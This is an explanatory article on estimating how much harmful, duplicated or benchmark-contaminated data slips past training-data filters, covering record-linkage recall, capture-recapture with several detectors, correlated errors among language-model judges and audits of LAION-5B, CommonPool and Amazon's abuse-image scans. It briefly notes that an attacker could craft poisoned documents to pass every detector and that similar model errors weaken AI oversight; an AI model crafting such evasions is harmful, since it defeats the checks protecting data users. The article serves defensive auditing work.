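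Studies of record linkage rarely report how many matches they lose to blocking. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) mentions an exception, a search for duplicates in a list of 176,000 businesses. Blocking selected an estimated 3,050 of an estimated 3,219 duplicate pairs, so it lost about 5%. If the later comparison had found 95% of the duplicate pairs it received, its developers could have reported 95% recall, but recall for the whole process would have been only 90%.

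### Estimating recall from the number of links

A developer can sometimes estimate recall just by counting how many links each record has. Blakely and Salmond published this method in 2002 for linking death records to a census. The method assumes that every record on a list has exactly one true counterpart in the other collection. Linking finds that counterpart with probability *R*, the recall, and may also add accidental links to other records.

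If the accidental links are independent and average *a* per record, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which has a variance equal to its mean. The true link has a mean of *R* and a variance of *R*(1 − *R*). Adding the two kinds of link gives

mean = *R* + *a*

variance = *R*(1 − *R*) + *a*

mean − variance = *R*²

Suppose the records have 1.1 links on average, with a variance of 0.29. The mean minus the variance is 0.81, and recall is the square root of that, 0.9. The remaining 0.2 links per record are accidental. This method doesn't require reading any pairs or assuming that titles and authors are independent.

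Dasylva and Goussanou of Statistics Canada tested an extended version of the method on job applicants to the Canadian public service. They took 63,155 people with two records each and put one record in each of two lists. They then selected pairs with the same partial birthdate and a similar-sounding given name or surname. The applicants also had a unique identifier, so they knew the true matches.

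| Links per record | Records | True counterpart missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,659 | 1,659 |
| 1 | 53,951 | 116 |
| 2 | 6,875 | 8 |
| 3 to 5 | 670 | 1 |

The method missed 1,784 true matches, or 2.8%. Counting only the records without links would give 2.6%, because 125 of the records whose true match was missed had an accidental link instead. The simple formula gives a miss rate of 3.4% for these counts (mean 1.105, variance 0.172). Dasylva and Goussanou's estimates, which use the full distribution of link counts, range from 2.98% to 3.03%.

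The simple formula can fail badly if some records have more accidental links than others. Suppose recall is 0.9 and the average number of accidental links is still 0.2, but they all belong to a tenth of the records, which average two each. The extra variance would lower the estimated recall to 0.67. Short benchmark questions with common wording could easily have this effect. If the accidental links were even more concentrated, the variance could exceed the mean, and then the formula would have no solution.

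Dasylva and Goussanou deal with this by dividing records into several classes, each with its own recall and average number of accidental links. They estimate the classes from the link counts and calculate overall recall as a weighted average across classes. Their model still requires the decision about each pair to depend only on the two records involved, so it excludes systems that keep only the best match for each record. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) adapts the approach to two incomplete lists, because linkage errors can bias population estimates based on the lists' overlap.

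The formula assumes that each listed item has exactly one true counterpart in the corpus, which is usually false for web data. If half the items on a takedown list are absent from the crawl and the rest appear once, the formula counts the absent items as misses and gives a recall of 0.45 when the true value is 0.9. If every item appears twice, it gives an impossible recall of 1.27. A real list would probably contain some items with no copies in the crawl and others with hundreds.

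A developer could restore the condition by first removing existing copies of the listed items and then planting one altered copy of each. *Hubble* (2025), a study of how language models memorise text, prepared its data in a similar way. To know exactly how many times each planted text appeared, the researchers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the longer planted texts. Doing the same for short test questions would have removed too many documents, so they instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the training data.

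If a developer plants one copy of each item and keeps the identifiers, they can count the copies that the matching missed, as in an ordinary planted-document test. The link-count model is more useful if the pipeline discards identifiers, or if an outside company does the matching and returns only the number of links for each item. Both methods measure recall for the kinds of alteration that the developer planted.

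### Removing benchmark questions

Benchmark *decontamination* is probably the form of record linkage that language-model developers describe most often. The software usually looks for an n-gram shared by a training document and a benchmark question, which is a form of blocking, and then checks how much more of the text matches. To save time, Ettinger and colleagues check only a sample of the n-grams in each training document and examine the surrounding text when one matches.

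In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) searched about 62 million documents for questions from nine benchmarks. They found 243 with exact or nearly exact overlap, about 4 in a million, and called this rate negligible. They removed these documents and described the resulting training data as free of contamination.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used a broader rule on a different corpus. They removed every document that shared any sequence of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks, which came to about 820,000 of 630 million documents, or 0.13%. This rate is more than 300 times the one Gowtham and colleagues found, but the corpus was not necessarily 300 times as contaminated, because the number of matches depends heavily on the rule and the two teams used different benchmarks. A web page and a benchmark may share a sequence only because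 both quote the same encyclopaedia passage.

Kim and colleagues then selected new training sets of 126 million documents from the cleaned corpus. They scanned a sample of a million documents from each and found no matches. They inferred that the training data contained no benchmark overlap and that the model could not have memorised the questions. The evidence supports only the conclusion that documents sharing a 13-word sequence with benchmark text were absent or very rare.

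If the software worked correctly, the second scan would necessarily find nothing, because the first had already removed every document that met the rule. Suppose another 100,000 documents contained paraphrased or translated benchmark questions without sharing 13 consecutive words with the originals. Both scans would have missed them all, so a re-scan that finds no matches can't be used to estimate how many such documents remain.

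Re-scans are still useful for finding software faults, such as a file that the removal step skipped. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, describes a scan that flagged 1,955 lines of training data. Reviewers judged three to be false positives, and the developers removed the other 1,952. A second scan flagged only the same three lines, which is good evidence that the removal worked. However, the first scan covered only 554 of the 567 benchmark files, and repeating it with the same files could not reveal questions copied from the other 13.

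Other developers are more cautious about what their scans show. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports removing 23 examples but says its audit is "not a proof of zero contamination". *K2-Horizon* (2026) says its scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions. That scan found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, about 87% of them nearly exact. The 87% figure does not show that most contamination is word for word, since the scan could find little else.

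A developer needs a different kind of search to look for what a word-matching rule misses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects possible matches with two measures of similarity and then uses a language model to judge each one. The pipeline removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining. These examples matched 6% of the benchmark questions. The pipeline could still miss a paraphrase that neither measure selects, because the language model judges only the selected matches.

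Loosening the similarity threshold can remove too much. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) studied how to decontaminate problems used for reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model learns from whether its answers are correct. Many of these problems come from templates that reuse a scenario with different numbers. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, reviewers judged 88% of the sampled removals to be wrong. The researchers' existing policy combines clear matches with a language model's judgement of ambiguous ones. In a sample of six removals under that policy, reviewers confirmed no mistakes but left one case unresolved. Even if that removal was correct, a sample this small can only rule out an error rate above about 39%.

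Measuring missed matches directly requires a sample of the pairs that the filter did not link. Missed matches can be anywhere among the pairs that no stage of the process identified, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of Statistics Canada Symposium 2016*. Drawing those pairs at random would be impractical here because so few would be matches. The 303,139 benchmark items that Kim and colleagues used and the 126 million documents in one of their training sets form about 38 trillion pairs. If 100,000 documents each paraphrased one item, only about one pair in 380 million would be a match.

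Sampling documents would be much more practical. A compute-intensive search that can recognise paraphrases and translations could find the benchmark items most similar to each sampled document, and a reviewer could then judge whether they overlap. If the 126 million documents included 100,000 paraphrases, a random sample of 10,000 should include about eight. If the sample contained none, and the search and the reviewers made no mistakes, we could be 95% confident that at most about 38,000 documents in the full dataset overlap with the benchmarks.

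## Estimating what several detectors all missed

A developer who runs two different detectors on the same crawl can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many harmful documents both missed. If detector A caught nearly everything that detector B found, A probably caught most of the harmful text. If the two detectors flagged mostly different documents, a lot of harmful text probably got past both.

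Biologists call this method *capture-recapture* because they first used it to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to C. G. J. Petersen's 1896 estimate of the number of fish entering a Danish fjord and F. C. Lincoln's 1930 estimate of the number of waterfowl. The method resembles a test with planted documents, except that the documents B finds serve as the test set for A.

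### Two detectors

Suppose A finds 8,000 harmful documents, B finds 6,000, and reviewers confirm all of them. The lists have 4,800 documents in common. A therefore caught 4,800 of B's 6,000, or 80%. If A also caught 80% of all the harmful documents, there must be 10,000. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 8,000 × 6,000 / 4,800 = 10,000

Together the detectors found 9,200 different documents, so an estimated 800 escaped both. The same figure comes directly from

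missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 3,200 × 1,200 / 4,800 = 800

Reviewers only have to read the documents the detectors flagged. With random sampling, they would have to read about 3.7 million documents from a kept set of 989 million, and find none harmful, to rule out more than 800 harmful documents in the set.

The sampling error is also small. Webster and Kemp's formula gives a standard deviation of about 41, for a 95% range of roughly 720 to 880. But the estimate becomes very unreliable when the overlap is small. In an epidemiological example that they recalculate, lists of 323 and 101 people had only 3 people in common, which gives an estimated total of about 11,000 with a standard deviation of 7,600.

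### Testing the assumptions

The narrow range of 720 to 880 is correct only if five assumptions hold. The detectors must search the same fixed collection, their lists must contain no false alarms, and the developer must match documents across the lists without error. The detectors must work independently, and every harmful document must have the same chance of being caught. The table shows how the example changes when one of these assumptions fails.

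| What goes wrong | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 800 |
| 5% of the overlap goes unmatched | 1,086 | 800 |
| Each list has 1,000 false alarms, none of them shared | 1,925 | 800 |
| Both lists contain the same 1,000 false alarms | 662 | 800 |
| The detectors tend to catch the same documents (odds ratio of 5) | 800 | 4,000 |
| The crawl has 5,000 more harmful documents that neither detector can recognise | 800 | 5,800 |

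A developer can usually make sure that both detectors search the same collection. The common mistake would be to use logs from an ordinary pipeline, where B sees only the documents that A passed. No document can then be on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. Using crawls from different dates also distorts the estimate. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, compared 15 crawls of German university websites and found that about 27% of the addresses changed each year. If A searched one year's crawl and B the next, that turnover would reduce the expected overlap from 4,800 to about 3,500 and raise the estimated total from 10,000 to 13,700. Paris and colleagues correct for turnover by measuring how the overlap shrinks as the gap between crawls grows, then extending that trend back to a gap of zero. They estimate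 that each crawl captured about 46% of the addresses it could have reached.

Matching is easy when both detectors report the same document identifiers. It is harder if an outside company searches its own copy of the crawl, or if deduplication has kept a different copy of a page for each detector. Dasylva and colleagues explain that missed matches make the lists look less complete than they are, while false matches have the opposite effect. A second review of the flagged documents removes most false alarms, though reviewers may share some of the detectors' mistakes.

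Independence is much harder to ensure. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an *odds ratio*:

odds ratio = (found by both × missed by both) / (found only by A × found only by B)

An odds ratio of 1 means the detectors are independent. Rearranging the formula shows that the number missed by both is the Lincoln–Petersen figure multiplied by the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 5 gives 5 × 800 = 4,000. The developer cannot calculate the odds ratio from the two lists, because it depends on the number missed by both, and every odds ratio fits the three observed counts perfectly.

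Detectors can be dependent even if neither has any influence on the other. It is enough that some documents are harder to catch than others. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, one model passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur. Suppose a crawl has equal numbers of easy and hard documents, and the detectors are independent within each group:

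| | Harmful documents | A catches | B catches | Both catch | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 90% | 80% | 4,320 | 120 |
| Hard | 6,000 | 30% | 20% | 360 | 3,360 |
| Total | 12,000 | 7,200 | 6,000 | 4,680 | 3,480 |

The totals give an estimate of 711 missed documents, about a fifth of the true number. The odds ratio is 4.9, entirely because both detectors perform worse on the same half of the documents. If the developer could tell the two halves apart and apply the formula to each, both estimates would be exactly right.

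Only one of the two detectors has to give every harmful document an equal chance of being found. A random sample does this by design, so if careful reviewers read one as detector B, the estimate is right on average, however uneven A's performance is. But if a crawl of a billion documents contained 10,000 harmful ones, a random sample of a million would include only about 10 of them, and the estimate would be very imprecise.

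### Three or more detectors

A third detector reveals some of the dependence between the first two. Suppose A and B have an odds ratio of 5, so they really missed 4,000 documents. Detector C then searches the same crawl, and reviewers again confirm what it finds.

| | C catches | C misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both A and B | 3,840 | 960 |
| Found only by A | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Found only by B | 600 | 600 |
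| Found by neither A nor B | 800 | unknown |

We can count all four combinations of A and B among the documents that C caught. Their odds ratio is 3,840 × 800 / (1,600 × 600) = 3.2. If A and B have the same odds ratio among the documents that C missed, the number that all three missed is 3.2 × 1,600 × 600 / 960 = 3,200. The three detectors found 10,000 different documents, so the estimated total is 13,200, which is correct.

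Applying the two-detector formula to each pair gives totals of 10,000 for A and B, 10,059 for A and C, and 9,243 for B and C. All three are far too low, and the estimate for B and C is below the number of documents already found. Estimates from different pairs can agree because all the detectors miss the same documents, so agreement can falsely reassure a developer.

Statisticians usually do this calculation with a *log-linear model*, in which the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of the table is a sum of terms. With three detectors, these are a baseline, a term for each detector, one for each pair, and one for all three together. That makes eight terms, but the table has only seven known counts, so statisticians usually set the last term to zero, an assumption called *no highest-order interaction*. For three detectors, this means that A and B have the same odds ratio whether or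 not C caught the document. For two detectors, it means that they are independent.

Adding detectors never removes the need for this assumption. With ten detectors there are 1,024 terms but only 1,023 known counts. Suppose the crawl in the example also contained 5,000 documents that none of the three detectors could recognise. The odds ratio among the documents C missed would be 8.2 instead of 3.2, but the seven known counts would be the same. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that two models can fit the observed data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They advise researchers who cannot justify such an assumption not to publish an estimate.

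They also criticise the common habit of setting more of the terms to zero to get a more precise estimate. We can at least test these extra restrictions against the data, but if the restrictions are wrong, the estimated total can be badly biased.

When the analyst knows only that the missing term lies within certain limits, a sensitivity analysis by Sun and colleagues gives a range for the total. In the example, if the odds ratio among the documents C missed is between half and twice the visible one, between 1,600 and 6,400 documents remain. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to models that account for people's characteristics.

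Using such characteristics is a more flexible version of making separate estimates for easy and hard documents. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, used this approach on three lists of people killed in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024, some of which lacked details such as age. They estimate 59,441 deaths (95% interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 10% below earlier estimates and 26% above the official figure. Missing details would be less of a problem for a developer, who knows the language, length and website of every document. But those details may not explain why some harmful documents are hard to detect, and the method still assumes no highest-order interaction among documents with the same characteristics.

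Anne Chao's 1987 estimator aims only for a lower bound. With *K* detectors, let *f*₁ be the number of documents that exactly one detector found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found:

missed by all ≥ [(*K* − 1)/*K*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The idea is that documents found by only one detector are the most similar to those that none found. In the example, *f*₁ is 3,000 and *f*₂ is 3,160, so the bound is about 950, well below the true 3,200. The formula allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but it assumes that the detectors are equally good and otherwise independent. If each detector specialises in a different kind of harm, *f*₂ will be small and the supposed lower bound can be far above the true number.

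### False alarms and changing majorities

Capture-recapture normally requires someone to confirm every document on the lists. *Latent-class models* are meant to avoid this by treating harmfulness as a hidden property. They assume that some share of documents are harmful and that each detector has its own recall and false-positive rate. With three detectors and a crawl of known size, the developer can estimate these rates much as Fellegi and Sunter did for linking records, again assuming that the detectors' results are independent among harmful documents and among harmless ones.

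Assuming that detectors make mistakes independently is risky when harmful documents are rare. Suppose 10,000 documents in a crawl of a billion are harmful, and each of three detectors wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about a million. If the mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly flag only about one document. But if 1% of each detector's false alarms are pages that fool all three, such as lurid scenes from thrillers, all three will wrongly flag about 10,000. A model that assumes independence will probably count these pages as harmful, because all three detectors flagged them.

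Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, show how sensitive a related method is to false alarms. They wanted to know how many errors remain in a database after online workers have checked random parts of it. Their starting point was another of Chao's estimators, from 1992:

total errors = different errors found / (1 − *f*₁/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of votes that mark a record as an error, and *f*₁ is the number of errors with only one such vote. If many errors have only one vote, there are probably others that every detector missed.

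One simulation used 1,000 pairs of records, of which 100 were duplicates. Each task showed a worker 20 random pairs, and workers recognised 90% of the duplicates they saw. After 100 tasks, the workers had found 83 duplicates with 180 votes, and 30 of those duplicates had only one vote. The estimated total was 83 / (1 − 30/180), or 99.6, very close to the true total of 100.

Chung and colleagues then gave the workers a 1% chance of wrongly marking a good pair as a duplicate. This added 19 false duplicates, and the estimate rose to 102 / (1 − 46/208), or 131. The false alarms raise the estimate in two ways, because they add to the number of errors found and most of them have only one vote. A record with a single vote may be a difficult error that others overlooked or a good record that one worker misjudged, and both count the same in the formula.

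Their alternative, SWITCH, counts changes in the majority vote on each record. Every record starts out as clean, and a switch occurs if the first vote marks it as an error, and again whenever later votes produce a tie. A vote that leaves the majority unchanged counts as another sighting of the latest switch. SWITCH then uses Chao's formula to predict how many more switches would occur if voting continued. It adds the predicted switches to the number of records that the majority considers errors if that number has been rising, and subtracts them if it has been falling. A single false alarm affects the estimate less because later voters usually overrule it.

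One test of SWITCH used a list of 858 restaurant records, with 106 duplicates among its 367,653 possible pairs. A random 2% of the pairs would contain only about two duplicates, so estimates from small samples varied widely even with perfect labels. Workers instead checked 1,264 uncertain pairs chosen by a similarity score, 12 of which were true duplicates. They wrongly marked many pairs as duplicates, which made a version of Chao's estimator inaccurate even though it was designed to tolerate some of these errors. SWITCH came close to the true number well before the majority vote did.

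SWITCH also performed best on a set of products with 607 duplicates among 13,022 uncertain pairs, where workers missed duplicates more often. On 1,000 home addresses, 90 of them malformed, it overestimated at first and then approached the correct number.

The main limitation of SWITCH for training data is that it estimates only the errors that a majority of workers would recognise if an unlimited number of similar workers checked the data. Chung and colleagues say that it cannot estimate errors that are very hard to detect, and they assume that workers do better than guessing. They suggest using automatic classifiers in place of workers, but a developer has only a few classifiers, and more votes from the same ones would not correct a mistake they all make.

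### Language models make the same mistakes

Recent tests show that models from different companies are often not independent enough for these methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed, explained little of this overlap.

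The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula used for pages from one website, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Methods for weighting the votes, including a latent-class model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve, even when given the correct answers. The average error rate and correlation imply an odds ratio of about 5.8 between two models' errors. If two detectors were that dependent, the estimate of missed documents in the first example would rise from 800 to about 4,600.

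Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found stronger dependence among better models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was preferable. On a general test, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. These figures imply odds ratios of about 40 on the general test and 19 on the safety dataset. They are only a rough guide here, because choosing between two answers is a different task from finding harmful documents, but an odds ratio of 19 would raise the 800 to about 15,000.

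Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models each failed half the time and their errors were independent, they would all fail on about 0.003% of the questions.

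Even moderate dependence between detectors noticeably changes the estimate of what they all missed. In *Safety-Flag*, the moderation models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively. If their misses were independent, 17% of harmful items would get past both. With an odds ratio of 5 between their misses, the share would be 26%. It could be as high as 34.5%, if ShieldGemma missed everything that Llama Guard 3 missed.

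Developers can reduce the problem by choosing detectors that work differently, even if one of them is less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight ones, which implies an odds ratio of about 1.6. Pairing a leading model with a small one could therefore give a better estimate of what both missed than pairing two leading models. People may also be useful, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three language models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

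### Comparisons with known totals

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many defects they all missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared models that allow for differences between inspectors, between defects, or both. Most estimates were too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the models was accurate enough.

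They recommend the *jackknife*, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. It calculates how much the count would fall if each inspector were left out in turn, and uses this to predict what additional inspectors would find. The simplest version estimates the number missed as *f*₁(*K* − 1)/*K*. For the three detectors above, this gives 2,000, which is closer to the true 3,200 than Chao's lower bound but still much too low.

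The estimates can err in either direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents from a student project, which contained naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Estimating the number of components with defects*, a case study of software releases by Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues, reports that capture-recapture and two other kinds of method worked "quite well". Their aim was to help managers decide whether to release the software, which may require less accuracy than showing that almost nothing dangerous remains.

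Literature searches often produce high estimates of completeness that can't be checked because the true total is unknown. In one medical review described by Webster and Kemp, one author found 177 relevant papers, another found 265, and 171 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about 4 papers missed, with between 97.6% and 99.5% of the relevant papers found by the two together. If both authors tended to miss the same kind of paper, perhaps because its title was unclear, the number missed could be much higher. Webster and Kemp warn that the method does worst when one group of items is much harder for both searchers to find.

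### When the estimate is a lower bound

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, if the detectors tend to catch the same documents and the developer has dealt with other sources of error by searching the same collection with both, confirming every document and matching the lists reliably. According to Paris and colleagues, for example, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 by comparing the pages indexed by six search engines. They called their estimate a lower bound because the engines tended to index the same pages. Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others, and got a figure about 2.5 times as high.

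Detectors that specialise in different kinds of text can make the estimate far too high. Suppose a crawl has 5,000 pornographic documents and 5,000 with weapons instructions. Detector A catches 90% of the pornography and 10% of the instructions, and detector B does the reverse. Each finds 5,000 documents, but only 900 are on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of about 18,700 missed by both. The true number is 900. The estimate also rises when copies of the same document aren't matched across the lists, or when a detector raises false alarms that the other doesn't. Shared blind spots push the estimate down. When both kinds of error are present, they may partly cancel or one may dominate, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

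An upper bound requires a limit on the odds ratio. If a developer can justify a range from 1 to 10, both detectors missed between 800 and 8,000 documents in the first example, before allowing for sampling error. Planted documents can help justify the range. Suppose A catches 400 of 500 planted documents, B catches 300, and both catch 270, leaving 70 that neither catches. The odds ratio is 270 × 70 / (130 × 30), or about 4.8, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 7.8. Applying this ratio to the real lists gives about 3,900 missed documents, with a range of roughly 2,400 to 6,200.

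As in any test with planted documents, the range does not cover kinds of harmful documents that nobody thought to plant. If an attacker has made sure that poisoned documents pass both detectors, the overlap between the lists puts no upper limit on how many there are.

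## What outside audits found in released datasets

Most of the checks described so far need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the data. But anyone can check a public dataset, and outside researchers have searched several that their makers had already filtered. The figures these researchers published look similar but mean different things.

A *floor* is a count of items that somebody found and confirmed, so the dataset contains at least that many. An *estimate* is a count from a random sample, scaled up to the whole dataset, and can have a confidence interval. A count of *flags* is the number of items a detector picked out but nobody confirmed, which can be far too high because of false alarms or too low because of misses.

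### Confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B and NudeNet

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Before releasing the dataset, LAION used a model to classify each image's content and removed images that matched a list of unwanted keywords. It also published an estimated probability that each remaining image was unsafe.

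*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse images. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the search in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The law did not allow the researchers to look for such images themselves, so they sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks images against known abuse material. At its default rate of about five links a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so Thiel started with the images that LAION's score rated most likely to be unsafe.

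Researchers then used the confirmed matches to search for similar images. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 further candidates. A classifier also flagged possible abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, checked them where it could.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The confirmed count is a minimum, since some of the other 2,218 may well be child sexual abuse material too. The charity checking the images could not always tell how old a person was.

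Thiel's figures have no confidence interval because Thiel searched where abuse images were most likely to be. A random sample would have been useless, since at the confirmed rate only about one image in 5.8 million would be an abuse image. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the search found. About 30% of the links were already dead, but models trained while those links still worked may have learned from the images.

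LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that it compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with hashes that Thiel supplied. It removed the 2,236 links that matched, without looking at any of the images.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links its partners knew about, because many of those links are probably dead. It also concludes that suspected links total about one or two thousand, but this doesn't follow, because the comparison could find only exact copies of listed images.

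LAION's own figures suggest that the charities' lists were incomplete. Thiel's hashes matched 1,714 links, about 1,100 of which matched neither charity's list. Some may be false alarms, but others could be altered copies or images that only another organisation had listed. If we treat Thiel's hashes and the charities' lists as two detectors, the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives a total of about 3,150. This estimate is unreliable because unconfirmed flags push it up and the charity's role in Thiel's audit probably pushes it down, but it is still a reason not to treat 2,236 as the maximum.

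LAION also removed images that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and a suspicious caption. It says it chose 0.95 because no identified abuse image scored lower. Yet it also recorded in its log 92 images that Thiel had detected below that score. LAION had hashes for those 92, but the new rule would keep any similar image that was not on a hash list. Thiel had also searched mainly among high-scoring images, so verification bias would make low-scoring abuse images look rarer than they are.

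The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also audited a dataset it chose itself. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train nudity detectors. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the charity reported nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew about. The charity used image matching and manual review but did not look for material that was new to it, so the count is close to a minimum, except that some of the suspected images may not be abusive material. The report mentions no filtering by NudeNet's compilers, so the count may show what unfiltered collection brings in rather than what a filter missed.

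The problem can spread to other datasets because developers use nudity detectors to filter them. The charity looked at 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 29 relied on a detector trained on that dataset.

### Estimates of personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, links to 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers filtered out images and captions that their tools classified as explicit or toxic. They also ran a face detector so that the standard download script could blur the detected faces.

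Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, sampled a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million links, of which 21.4% no longer worked. To find résumés, they used software to extract the text from each image and searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae", which turned up 3,634 images they could open. They narrowed these by hand to 805 legible résumés that did not look fake, and then to 168 whose owners they could match to a public profile or news story.

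Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such résumés in the full dataset. Hong and colleagues published a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000, which is wider than the ordinary interval of about 144,000 to 195,000 because they were making several estimates at once.

The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for résumés that the word search missed, or for real people without a public profile, so Hong and colleagues call their result a lower bound. If all 805 legible résumés belonged to real people, the estimate would be 805,000, far outside the interval.

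Auditors tested the face blurring by running a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector found none. Manual checks showed that 854 of these contained human faces, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is about 109 million images with unblurred faces, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

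This figure is probably also too low. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and about 1,500 images in which the original detector found at least one face but Rekognition found more. But most of the confirmed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, so a count of recognisable people would be smaller.

The blurring may work less well on the most sensitive images. Hong and colleagues found 139 images with faces whose text linked a full name to a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The original detector had found no face in 20 of them (14%). By comparison, confirmed misses made up about 5% of all images where Rekognition found a face. This comparison is only suggestive because the 139 images are not a random sample of sensitive images.

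Software flagged possible government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions, but many of these were random strings of digits. Hong and colleagues confirmed by eye that the sample included passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes, but they did not estimate how many such documents the full dataset contains.

### Flags at Amazon and in web text

Amazon's disclosures about its own data show how misleading a count of flags can be, although they are not an outside audit. In 2025, Amazon compared billions of items from the public web with hashes of known abuse material before training its models. It removed the 1,098,047 matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

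The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying the company set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon said in its transparency report for 2025 that 99.60% were false positives. The other 4,376 were real, so the filter's precision was 0.4%.

Meanwhile, many people misunderstood the reports. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of them in the first half of 2025 under a checkbox marked "Generative AI". For six months, journalists and a Senate press release cited NCMEC's totals as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but Amazon says none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

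The 4,376 items are a minimum for the data Amazon collected, but not for the data it trained on, because it removed them before training. The company hasn't published an estimate of what its scan missed. It says it has since improved its detection and greatly reduced false positives. If it did this by raising the threshold, the scan may now miss more altered copies.

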